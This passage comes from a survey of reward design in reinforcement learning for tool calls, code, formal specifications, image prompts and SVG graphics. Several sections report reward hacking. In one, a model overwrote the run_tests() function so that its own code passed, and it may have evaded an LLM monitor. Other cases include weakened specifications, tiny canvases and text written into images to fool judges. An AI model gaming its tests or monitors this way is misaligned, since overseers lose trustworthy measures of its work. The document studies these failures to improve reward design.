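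The results of Qian and colleagues also suggest that call matching teaches single calls better than long tasks. Training raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score from 66.02% to 86.17% on one set of single calls, and from 4.25% to 18.12% on conversations with several turns. Their 3-billion-parameter model rose from 42.52% to 81.58% on the single calls and from 1.00% to 3.75% on the conversations. Long conversations are harder for any model, so the training method alone does not explain the difference.

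Call matching can nevertheless improve results. Qian and colleagues gave their models a web search tool and scored only their final answers on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require several facts. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 52.0% to 60.0% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 20.8% to 44.0%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered only three more questions correctly, improving from 69.6% to 72.0%.

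### When the reward is also the test

Laskar and colleagues ran a larger comparison of reinforcement learning and imitation of reference calls, using six models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three sets of training data. To make the comparison fair, they used the same function to compute the reward in training and the accuracy in testing. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, imitation produced more accurate tool calls in 15 of 18 cases.

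This design is suitable for comparing training methods, but it cannot show whether matching a reference call produces the right result, because the test has the same errors as the reward. If the function rejects a call that would have worked, it does so in both training and testing. If a reference call is wrong, a model that learns to reproduce such calls gets a higher reward and a higher test score.

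The design could reveal a narrower problem, in which a model learns to collect partial credit at the expense of complete calls. Its accuracy would then fall, because the reward gives partial credit but the published accuracy counts only exact matches. This may have happened to the 4-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on the ToolACE dataset fell from 28.1% before training to 25.5% after reinforcement learning on that same dataset. Without the partial scores, nobody can tell whether the reward rose as accuracy fell.

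On another dataset, xLAM, the same training cut the model's accuracy from 76.6% to 41.4%. In 56.1% of the ToolACE examples, the right response is to call no tool, and declining then earns the full reward, so the model may have learned to decline too often. Every xLAM example requires a call. However, the same training raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on xLAM from 68.1% to 73.5%.

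To find a gap between matching reference calls and using the tool successfully, researchers need a second measurement that does not depend on those calls. They could run the model's calls in a copy of the system before and after training. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes having experts judge the full record of each attempt and looking for cases where they disagree with the benchmark's result.

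### Comparing final states

Some benchmarks check what the calls changed instead of the calls themselves. In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules and makes calls that change a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected one. An agent can pass even if it cancels the right order with an unexpected tool, but it fails if it cancels another customer's order. For this to work, the designers had to write each task so that the rules and the customer's wishes allow only one final database.

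*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) gives the example of filling a fuel tank. Two calls that each add 10 units leave the tank in the same state as one call that adds 20, but strict call matching rejects them if the reference is the single call. The paper's benchmark therefore scores the final state separately from the calls.

Developers can also use the final state as a reward. *StateForge* (2026) computes

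goal = required changes made / (required changes + unwanted changes)

and combines it with a small score for format:

reward = 0.9 × goal + 0.1 × format

The table shows how this reward and two of the call-matching rules apply to the cancellation request if each altered order counts as one change.

| What the model's calls do | Partial credit (Laskar and colleagues) | All or nothing (Zhang and colleagues) | Changes made (*StateForge*) |
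|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the right order with the expected tool | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Cancel a stranger's order | 0.83 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Cancel the right order with another tool | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cancel the right order and alter another one | 0.90 | 0 | 0.55 |

Rewarding the final state requires a working copy of the system that the model can safely change, and it misses anything that doesn't change that state. The database stays the same whether an agent looks up another customer's address, answers a question correctly, or falsely tells the customer that a refund is on its way. *EnvFactory* (2026) argues that neither the reference calls nor the final state is enough to settle whether an agent acted correctly. Its reward is a weighted average of the two, minus a penalty for long sequences of calls.

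### When call matching is enough

Call matching is adequate when a request has one correct call, the tool's interface is fixed and the call does not depend on earlier results. Suppose a user asks for the weather in Oslo, and the model has one weather tool with one argument, the city. Every call that works then matches the reference, so running the tool would add nothing to the score. The all-or-nothing rule suits such tasks best, provided the model succeeds often enough to learn from it.

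Developers can relax the first condition slightly. *AuditKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for evaluating models, lets them list several valid sequences of calls for one task. When arguments differ from the reference only in their values, *ToolLIFT* (2026) has a language model decide whether they mean the same thing. This allows a date written in another format to count as a match, but it also reintroduces a judge that can be wrong about meaning.

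The other two conditions are harder to relax. If a company changes its cancellation tool so that it also closes the customer's account, the model's call still matches the reference but has a different result. If the right order number depends on a search the model must run first, the reference is correct only for the search results in the recorded history.

The reference also has to be right. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) produces and checks references without people. One copy of a model generates a request, a list of tools and the reference call, and another copy learns to solve the request. A program checks that the reference uses a listed tool, includes the required arguments and takes nearly all its values from the request. The method then keeps only tasks on which the second copy's answers agree with the reference consistently enough. This training improved the original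 model's score on tool-calling benchmarks by 92.5% in relative terms. But agreement between two copies of one model cannot reveal a mistake that both make. If both confuse cancelling an order with returning it, the faulty task can pass every check, and training will reinforce the error.

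## Can code be rewarded without being run?

A tool call has few correct forms, but programmers can solve the same problem in many ways. A judge that does not run a program has to work out from the text alone whether the program would solve the problem.

### Four ways to score code from its text

The simplest method measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares the two programs' words and symbols as well as their grammatical structure, with structure counting for 70% of the score. SWE-RL, one of the methods that Masud and colleagues survey, uses a similarity score instead of tests to train models that repair real software. Such scores penalize a correct solution that takes a different approach from the reference.

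A *static checker* looks for likely faults without running the program. Ouyang and colleagues use Pylint, which flags undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style, and grades the program from 0 to 10. Pylint doesn't check the program against the task, so a tidy program that solves the wrong problem can score 10.

A *learned verifier* is a model that developers train on past attempts, each with a label for whether it worked. Given a new attempt, the model predicts the answer YES or NO, and the score is

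score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The labels usually come from running tests, so developers still have to run code, but they can do it in advance. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, trained a model to predict whether a new test for a program would run, cover more of the code and catch more deliberately planted bugs. Its average F1 score was 0.69 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds.)

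Developers can also have a general-purpose model grade the code against a *rubric*, a checklist of what a good solution should contain.

### What a learned verifier relies on

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned verifier with one that runs tests. A 32-billion-parameter model attempted each of the 500 repair problems in SWE-bench Verified 26 times, and each verifier picked one attempt per problem. A single attempt succeeded on 34.4% of the problems, and at least one of the 26 succeeded on 64.4%.

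Jain and colleagues' execution-based verifier ran every repair against the project's existing tests and new ones written by another model. The learned verifier read the problem, the repair and the full record of the agent's work, including its thoughts, its commands and their output. The two performed almost equally well, with the execution-based verifier picking a correct repair for 43.7% of the problems and the learned one for 42.8%.

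Jain and colleagues then trained versions of the learned verifier on less information. A version given only the finished repair picked correctly for 37.6% of the problems. Another, apparently given everything except the agent's thoughts, reached 41.4%. The researchers also examined a faulty repair that the verifier had approved. When predicting YES, the verifier attended most to the agent's claims that the fix worked and that it had handled unusual cases.

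They conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts. The numbers support a weaker claim, since removing the thoughts alone lowered performance by only 1.4 points. Removing the whole record, which also contains the output of any tests the agent ran, lowered it by 5.2 points. That output is good evidence about the repair, and it means an "execution-free" verifier may have access to test results even though it runs nothing itself.

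A verifier that gives any credit for confident thoughts would still be risky to use for reward, because a model can sound more confident without improving its repair. Jain and colleagues did not test this, because they used their verifier only to choose among finished attempts.

The execution-based verifier had different weaknesses. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the top-ranked correct repairs from the top-ranked incorrect ones. A few tests passed incorrect repairs and failed correct ones. Jain and colleagues therefore combined the two verifiers. They kept the repairs with the highest learned scores, ranked those by the number of tests passed, and used the learned score to break ties. The combination picked a correct repair for 51.0% of the problems, compared with 47.4% when it used only the project's existing tests, so the new tests helped despite their flaws.

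### A checklist for each repair

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a project's code and write a checklist for each problem, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marked each item as met or not met, and the score was the met items' share of the total weight. GPT-5 saw the agent's finished repair but not its thoughts, a precaution the researchers took because of the results in *R2E-Gym*.

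The model writes a more specific checklist when it can explore the code. Without access, it wrote that a repair should target "code paths handling relational operators". With access, it named the method to add and the class to add it to. Selecting repairs with the more specific checklists yielded a correct one more often, by 1.4 points for one repair model and 4.0 points for another.

The table shows how often each method picked a correct repair from 16 attempts on SWE-bench Verified.

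| Method of choosing | Repairs by Qwen3-32B | Repairs by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5's opinion of the repair | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist written by Claude | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklists also caught some problems that the official tests missed. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because one part of the program called another without a component it needed. The model's repair returned a box of size zero whenever the component was missing. This repair stopped the crash and passed every test, but it did not fix the cause and got a low checklist score.

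For repairs that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist, Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the failed items pointed to real problems. It judged 54% of the items useful and the rest redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. GPT-5 had also graded the repairs, so this was not an independent check.

A model trained on these checklists would therefore learn some unnecessary requirements. It might also learn to satisfy the wording of an item without fixing the problem. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the checklists only as a way to choose between repairs, and left training, including the risk of reward hacking, to future work.

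### Choosing well is not enough for training

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a learned verifier's scores. In early experiments, they compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at choosing repairs: one raised the success rate by 4.7 points and the other by 4.5. When used as a reward, the first improved the model steadily, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

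Choosing a repair depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses all the scores. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, two correct and two incorrect. One verifier gives the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.8 and the incorrect ones 0.3 and 0.2. Another gives the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.3 and the incorrect ones 0.8 and 0.7. Both give a correct attempt the highest score. But under GRPO, the second verifier's scores give the correct attempts advantages of about 0.99 and −1.65, and the incorrect ones 0.55 and 0.11. Training then makes both incorrect attempts more likely and one of the correct ones less likely.

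Shum and colleagues therefore propose two further measurements. The first is *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the example, the first verifier has an AUC of 1 and the second has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The other is *calibration*, which compares scores with success rates. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct. The verifier that caused the collapse had an AUC 0.095 lower than the other, and its calibration error was about three times as large.

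The two verifiers differed in both respects, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the collapse. Calibration may matter less than the comparison suggests when training compares attempts within a group. Halving every score would ruin a verifier's calibration but leave the GRPO advantages unchanged. Only errors that differ between attempts at the same problem would affect training. The AUC results have a related limitation. Shum and colleagues calculated AUC across all problems together, so a verifier can do well partly by giving higher scores to attempts at easy problems, which does not help to rank attempts at the same problem.

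They trained their final verifier on about 100,000 attempts, with labels from tests, and combined its score s with the test results:

- 1 + s if the repair passes the tests
- s if it fails
- s − 0.5 if the agent does not finish

Since s lies between 0 and 1, a failing repair can't score higher than a passing one. The verifier's score matters most, and its mistakes can do the most harm, when every attempt in a group fails the tests.

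The model trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, while the model trained on tests alone solved 51.8%, a difference of 15 problems. Training on the verifier's score alone brought faster progress at first but weaker results later. Shum and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the verifier but do not establish whether the model was exploiting them.

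On four other benchmarks, the verifier alone worked about as well as tests alone (success rates of 20.4% vs. 20.0%, 33.0% vs. 33.3%, 18.8% vs. 18.5%, and 31.3% vs. 30.0%). A poorly calibrated verifier, trained on only 5,000 attempts, had much lower success rates, of 10% to 21%. Verifiers trained on so little data could also get worse at choosing repairs when they had more attempts to choose from, because a larger set was more likely to include an incorrect repair that the verifier badly overrated.

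### Static checks compared with tests

Ouyang and colleagues compared five rewards on four code-writing models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from fully masked text and fill it in over many rounds. The rewards were the share of tests passed, the Pylint grade, similarity to a reference solution, whether the program followed the programming language's grammar, and whether the output contained any code at all. The table shows accuracy on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, for four of these rewards.

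| Model | Before training | Grammar | Similarity | Pylint | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 89.6% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% | 49.4% | 68.9% | 67.7% | 59.1% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.8% | 68.3% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to running tests, since it did better overall for three of the four models. Running tests roughly doubled the training time of the two left-to-right models, so replacing them saved up to 50%. For the diffusion models, the reward used made little difference to training time.

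Seed-Coder solved only one more of HumanEval's 164 problems with Pylint than with tests, and every training run used the same random seed, so chance could explain the difference. Pylint's lead was clearer for DiffuCoder. On the harder LiveCodeBench, DiffuCoder also improved from 13.4% to 15.5% with Pylint but fell to 12.3% with tests. Dream-Coder did better on that benchmark with tests (19.9%) than with Pylint (18.9%).

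Ouyang and colleagues used hard problems for the main comparison, which could also have favored Pylint because few programs pass and tests give little feedback. But when they trained the models on easier problems, tests still worked better for Qwen2.5-Coder and Pylint for DiffuCoder, as measured by HumanEval.

Surprisingly, a reward with no information about the task still helps. This may be because these models already know how to solve many of the problems but make careless mistakes that Pylint can detect. If so, the benefit should end once those mistakes are gone, and further training could then favor tidy programs that ignore the task.

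Ouyang and colleagues trained each model for at most 719 steps on 1,438 problems, which may have been too short to reveal this. The Pylint reward was still well below its maximum for every model, so none had found an easy way to maximize it. The published accuracy figures come from the end of training, so we can't tell from them whether accuracy had already peaked. A longer run with regular accuracy tests would be more informative.

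The clearest sign of exploitation comes from the grammar reward, which gives full marks to any program that parses. Training with it cut DiffuCoder's HumanEval accuracy from 65.2% to 49.4% and lowered its score on every other benchmark. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking. However, training with a test-based reward also lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval accuracy, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model exploited the grammar reward, and confirming it would require looking at the programs.

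### When the model replaces the tests

A model can exploit the reward even when its code is run. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, on programming problems and rewarded it when its code passed the tests. The training software ran the tests by calling a function named `run_tests()`. The researchers deliberately left a loophole that let the model replace this function by defining its own with the same name. The instructions mentioned the name but did not tell the model that it could replace the function.

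Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It began to do so regularly after 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, when training ended, 79% of its answers to evaluation problems passed only the model's own version of the tests. Another 14% were correct but replaced the tests anyway. When the researchers trained the model without the loophole, it almost never replaced the tests.

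The model learned this trick in far fewer steps than Ouyang and colleagues allowed. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different batch sizes and learning rates.

The reward depended on what happened when the code ran, but the model could rewrite the function that reported whether it had succeeded. Developers can prevent this by keeping the tests where the model's code cannot change them. Reading the code can also help. In some runs, the researchers had another language model monitor the answers for signs of the trick and penalized those it flagged. This monitor raised many false alarms but caught about 85% to 95% of cases. The penalty partly protected against the trick, but the model learned less about programming. In runs where the trick spread despite such monitoring, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points, possibly because the model had learned to evade it.

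### What a proof leaves out

A formal proof can cover every possible input without running the program, which no set of tests can do, but it only shows that the program meets its specification, and the specification may accept wrong outputs. The sorting specification that accepts an empty list is an extreme case, but stricter versions can also accept wrong outputs, as the table shows for the list 3, 1, 3.

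| Requirement for the output | A wrong output that meets it |
|---|---|
| Its values are in order | An empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same values as the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| It also contains each value the same number of times | None |

If a model writes both the program and the specification, and its reward depends only on a proof that the program meets the specification, it can earn the reward by weakening the specification. The same problem arises when a model writes the tests for its own code. Having people write the specification and fix it in advance prevents the model from weakening it.

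*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often specifications that pass a verifier are too weak. Six language models and two older tools that do not use language models wrote specifications for existing Java programs. Of the 14,936 specifications that passed, 3,395 (22.7%) had no *postcondition*, the part that defines what the program must return, so they required nothing of the output. The language models wrote 14,187 of the passing specifications, and 3,261 of those (23.0%) had no postcondition. In another 840 cases, the model had changed the program.

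One specification that passed was for a function that switches the case of letters and leaves other characters alone. It required only that a lowercase letter become *some* uppercase letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into "A" would satisfy it.

To find such weaknesses, Misu and colleagues collected correct inputs and outputs for each program. They altered the outputs, for example by adding 1 to a number, and checked whether the postcondition rejected the wrong values. Only 35.6% of the passing specifications both accepted most correct outputs and rejected most wrong ones. The exact figure is uncertain because a measure of this kind agreed with two doctoral students' overall judgments on only 67 of 100 specifications.

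Writing a specification from a description in ordinary language is closer to what users need. *Verus-SpecGym* tests this on 581 problems from programming contests, using inputs and outputs that the specification should accept and others that it should reject. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should for 76.6% of the problems, but that also rejected everything they should for only 57.8%. Testing only what a specification should accept would therefore have missed the errors in nearly one in five. The gap was smaller for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 82.4% and 77.8%.

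The model may have understood the problem despite these failures. The researchers found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a working program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification.

Some weak specifications are easy to spot. In *VERINA* (2025), for example, o4-mini wrote just "True" as the precondition for a task that restricted the inputs. But simple checks of a specification's form are unreliable. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a check of whether postconditions refer to definitions in the specification. A meaningful postcondition can fail this check, and one that is always true can pass it if it has a name. Testing a specification on concrete examples works better. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that wrongly allowed results below −1. The verifier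 accepted the program, but the tests exposed the mistake.

Weak specifications are common, but there is less evidence that training makes them more common. *Re:Form* (2025) studies reinforcement learning for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. An analysis of 115 failures found 60 specifications that were too weak and only four that were trivial. Many of the weak ones passed the verifier and failed only when compared with a reference specification. The small number of trivial specifications suggests that the model had not learned to write empty ones on a large scale, but it could still have learned to leave out the requirements that were hardest to prove.

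Misu and colleagues also optimized the instructions they gave a model, using the verifier's response as the score. Optimizing the weakest instructions raised the share of specifications that passed from 39.8% to 46.6% on one benchmark, but optimization never produced a higher share than the best handwritten instructions did. The experiment counted only how many specifications passed, so it does not show whether the specifications became weaker.

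## In image and graphics generation, should the reward fall on the prompt, the code or the picture?

A programmer can often tell what a program will do by reading it, because the programming language has fixed rules. An image generator has no such written rules. It learns from captioned pictures how to respond to words, and the surest way to find out what it will produce from a prompt is to run it.

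When developers train a language model to rewrite users' requests as prompts, they usually don't train the image generator. The judge can score the prompt, the picture or both.

### What a judge of the prompt cannot know

An image generator can produce the wrong picture from a prompt that is clear to a person. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that the prompt "Astronaut rides horse" produced an astronaut standing beside a horse. A longer prompt containing "an astronaut riding a horse" produced an astronaut on the horse. The two phrases mean the same thing, so a judge given only the text has no basis for scoring the second higher.

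Generators also limit how much text they accept. A judge that rewards detail may favor a long prompt even if the prompt's last sentences never reach the generator.

The best prompt can also depend on the generator. In one test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrote the requests, and the score for drawing the right number of objects fell from 0.75 to 0.68 with the generator FLUX and from 0.62 to 0.51 with Stable Diffusion 3. With PixArt-Σ, it rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.48. A judge given only the text would score a prompt the same for all three generators.

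### Training a rewriter on pictures

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 8,000 prompts and used another 1,000 for reinforcement learning. For each request, the model makes four attempts, each time reasoning about the scene and writing a prompt. FLUX.1-dev draws a picture from each prompt.

Two models then score every picture. ImageReward, which was trained on human preferences, estimates how much people would like it. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that can read images, rates its quality and how well it matches the original request. The two scores have equal weight. The reward also includes the points for format and for a length between 15 and 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). GRPO then compares the four total rewards.

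The table shows results with FLUX on GenEval, a benchmark of short requests that specify objects, colors, numbers and positions.

| Source of the prompt | Counting | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| After fine-tuning only | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
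| After both | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Before training, the rewriter helped with positions but made counting worse. Fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example text, barely changed the counting score. Reinforcement learning on the pictures alone recovered most of the loss, and the two stages together raised the score above what it was without the rewriter.

Scoring the picture did not improve a model that generated images without first reasoning about the scene. Its overall score was 0.68 both before and after reinforcement learning. The choice of judge mattered less. The score was 0.70 after training with ImageReward alone, 0.69 with GPT-4V alone and 0.72 with both together.

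GenEval may overstate the method's benefit, because Wu and colleagues modeled their training requests on its templates, although they removed any overlap. The gains were smaller on T2I-CompBench, which has more complex requests. With FLUX, the score for spatial relations rose from 0.25 to 0.33 and the score for numbers from 0.61 to 0.65, while the score for textures stayed at 0.65.

Much of what the rewriter learned from FLUX also worked with other generators. It raised Stable Diffusion 3's overall GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.75, but the counting score was slightly lower than with the original requests (0.60 against 0.62).

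### A model that judges its own pictures

Yang and colleagues used one model, with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite prompts and rate the resulting pictures. It writes eight prompts for each request, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws a picture from each prompt. The model then rates the pictures for beauty, likely human preference and relevance to the request. The prompts with the highest and lowest totals form a pair, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. The model also rates its own ratings, which provides further pairs for training it as a judge.

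After two rounds, the pictures were more attractive but matched the requests less closely. On one test set, an aesthetic score rose from 5.50 for the original requests to 6.59. The score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, fell from 0.27 to 0.24. The initial fine-tuning on example prompts caused most of this fall, lowering the CLIP score to 0.25. When Yang and colleagues left relevance out of the reward, the CLIP score ended at 0.22.

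Twenty volunteers, asked to choose the more appealing of two pictures, preferred the final model's picture to the fine-tuned model's about 55% of the time, but a picture can be appealing without containing what the user asked for. The model also hardly improved as a judge, predicting human preferences with 66.1% accuracy after fine-tuning and 66.4% after the first round of self-rewarding.

The model rewards itself, but only after seeing the pictures. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues trained a rewriter on a score for the prompt's text alone, so the case against such a reward rests mostly on argument. A judge of text would probably favor rich, orderly descriptions, and the counting scores show that a fuller prompt can produce a worse picture. This is evidence of a gap between a prompt's text score and the quality of its picture, but not that training on the text score would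 widen that gap.

A direct test would train two copies of a prompt rewriter, one rewarded by a judge of the rewritten prompts and the other by a judge of the pictures, and generate pictures from both copies' prompts throughout training. This would take little compute, given how quickly Wu and colleagues trained their rewriter.

### Code that draws

Language models can also draw by writing code. In SVG, a common format for icons and logos, a picture is a list of commands for drawing shapes, and a program called a renderer turns the list into pixels. Designers like the format because they can enlarge or edit the picture without losing quality.

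Developers usually train models to write SVG by having them predict the next token of reference code, without using the rendered picture. Suppose the reference places a circle at position 100 on a canvas 256 units wide, and each number is one token. A model that gives a 60% probability to 100 and 40% to 101 receives the same training loss as one that gives 60% to 100 and 40% to 900, even though moving the circle to 101 would be almost invisible and moving it to 900 would put it off the canvas. The loss also penalizes a model for drawing a square as four lines if the reference uses a rectangle.

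To make the picture count, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, added a second stage of training. The model sees a picture and writes 64 SVG programs to reproduce it. A renderer draws them all, and the reward combines several comparisons with the original. One compares pixels, after adjusting both pictures for brightness and contrast:

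pixel reward = 1 − average squared difference (but never below −1)

Others compare the outlines of shapes and the overall content, and a further term rewards short code.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, training on reference code reduced the pixel error on a set of difficult pictures from 23.10 to 8.60, and a second stage of training on the pictures reduced it to 4.01. A measure of visual similarity outside the reward also improved. Without the reference code, training on the pictures reduced the error only to 14.23, because the model did not know SVG well enough to produce good attempts.

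On a separate set of unfamiliar icons, the second stage made the pictures' content match better but worsened the pixel error from 6.16 to 7.38. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the higher pixel error to the icons' thin black lines, where a small shift changes many pixels.

### How the model cheated

Rendering the code did not prevent reward hacking. Rodriguez and colleagues describe three cases.

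In the first, the model declared a tiny canvas, such as one unit by one. The software rendered the program at that size and shrank the original to match, which removed nearly all the detail and made the two pictures look alike. The researchers fixed this by always rendering the program at the original's size.

The second case involved the reward for short code:

length reward = 1 − (excess / reference length)²

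Here the excess is the number of tokens beyond half the reference length. A program as long as the reference scores 0.75, and a program half that length or shorter scores 1, so this term doesn't stop the code from shrinking further. In some runs the programs kept getting shorter until the output was unusable. Giving this term a low weight at first and raising it gradually worked better than penalizing very short programs.

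In the third case, the model drew from a written description instead of a picture. It learned to write the description into the image as text, which CLIP scored as a close match. In response, the researchers removed such text before rendering and added a larger model as a judge.

Only the length reward scored the artifact. In the other two cases, the model exploited how the software measured the picture.

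### Shapes that nobody sees

A reward on the picture alone also misses some faults in the code. Later shapes in an SVG file can cover earlier ones, so a program can contain many useless shapes and still render correctly. This matters to a designer who wants to edit the file, because they need usable code as well as the right picture.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, report that their model tended to add redundant elements during reinforcement learning, which made the code longer without improving the picture. They added a term for code length that makes up 20% of the visual reward. It gives full credit to programs up to 1.5 times as long as the reference and none to those at least three times as long, with a smooth decline in between.

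The 7-billion-parameter model's programs averaged 8,910 tokens after training on reference code and 634 after the full procedure, and the pictures also improved. It is unclear how much the penalty contributed, because the main comparisons don't include a run without it. The evidence for the pile-up is also weak. Liu and colleagues write in one place that the code grew at first during reinforcement learning, and in another that it shortened rapidly from the start.

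Their model also uses the rendered picture as input. After a first attempt, it receives the original, its own drawing and a map of the differences, and then writes a corrected program. Only the corrected program earns the reward. A version of the model that learned from rendered pictures but never received its own drawing scored lower on content similarity (0.880 against 0.921).

### Scoring the picture as it grows

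A score for the finished picture treats every command in the program alike, including useless ones. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, therefore render the unfinished program after each drawing command and reward the change:

progress = score after the command − score before it

Suppose the picture's score starts at 0 and is 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 after each of four commands. If each command's reward is the change in score, the third gets −0.1 and the others get 0.3 each. A command that draws a shape hidden behind others gets 0 because it doesn't change the picture.

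Each token also receives some credit for later progress, multiplied by 0.9 for every token in between. About half the credit remains after seven tokens and almost none after fifty. Without this decay, the changes in score after any point would add up to the final score minus the score at that point, so a model could not gain by spoiling the picture and then repairing it. The decay weakens this protection but worked better in tests. Kaduri and colleagues add the progress credit to the usual GRPO advantage for the finished picture.

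The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on a set of illustrations.

| Reward | Pixel error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference code only) | 5.11 | 11,300 |
| Finished picture | 5.08 | 5,700 |
| Progress | 2.27 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1.17 | 2,500 |

Rewarding only the finished picture hardly changed the pixel error here, although it improved other measures of similarity. In a direct comparison, people preferred the pictures from the combined reward 74.0% of the time. The combined reward also produced shorter programs, probably because useless commands no longer got credit for a good picture.

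With SVG, developers can therefore get frequent feedback from the results themselves. Calculating the progress rewards took about half the training time, but the method still did better than rewarding only the finished picture for the same amount of time. It requires partial programs to produce meaningful pictures, and a half-written image prompt may not produce one.

### When the picture fools the judge

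A judge that sees the picture may still like things that people don't. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by training the image generator itself, a model called Janus-Pro. They compared three rewards:

- HPS, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
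- ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt

Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures with less accurate content. Training on either of the other two rewards produced simple scenes that centered on the requested objects but scored lower for beauty. Under every reward, including a combination of HPS and the detector, the pictures contained visual artifacts such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

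To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with a flawed and a clean picture for the same prompt. A judge got one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie. HPS averaged 0.53, barely better than chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM in 149. ImageReward, one of the two judges that Wu and colleagues used, did better but averaged only 0.68.

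The proposed correction, ArtifactReward, scores a picture by the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether it contains unrealistic flaws. An automatic procedure improved the question's wording using about 200 labeled pictures, keeping the versions that best separated flawed pictures from clean ones. It therefore selected prompts by their results. ArtifactReward averaged 0.80 on the pairs, though that would be too favorable if the pairs included pictures used to choose the wording.

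Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards. The table shows GPT-4o's realism scores for the 7-billion-parameter generator's pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Alone | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.57 | 0.65 |

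HPS is the clearest case of exploitation, because training raised the HPS score while realism fell below its starting level. The evidence from a smaller, 1-billion-parameter generator is weaker. Every reward raised that generator's realism, from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48, so the rewards may have failed to remove existing flaws rather than introduced new ones.

Adding ArtifactReward usually lowered the pictures' aesthetic scores. When it was combined with HPS, the larger generator's score fell from 0.65 to 0.58, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color. GPT-4o assigned these scores too, so they do not show whether human viewers would prefer the corrected pictures.

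## How can a planner be rewarded when another model carries out the plan?

A language model that receives a bad plan can ignore it and solve the task in its own way, so its success may be weak evidence that the plan was good. An image generator can't replace a bad prompt with a better one in this way.

### The credit problem

In many agent systems, a planner reads the task and writes a list of steps, and an executor carries them out. The two may be separate models or one model in two roles. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) instructs its planner to make every decision in advance, so that the executor needs "ZERO judgment calls".

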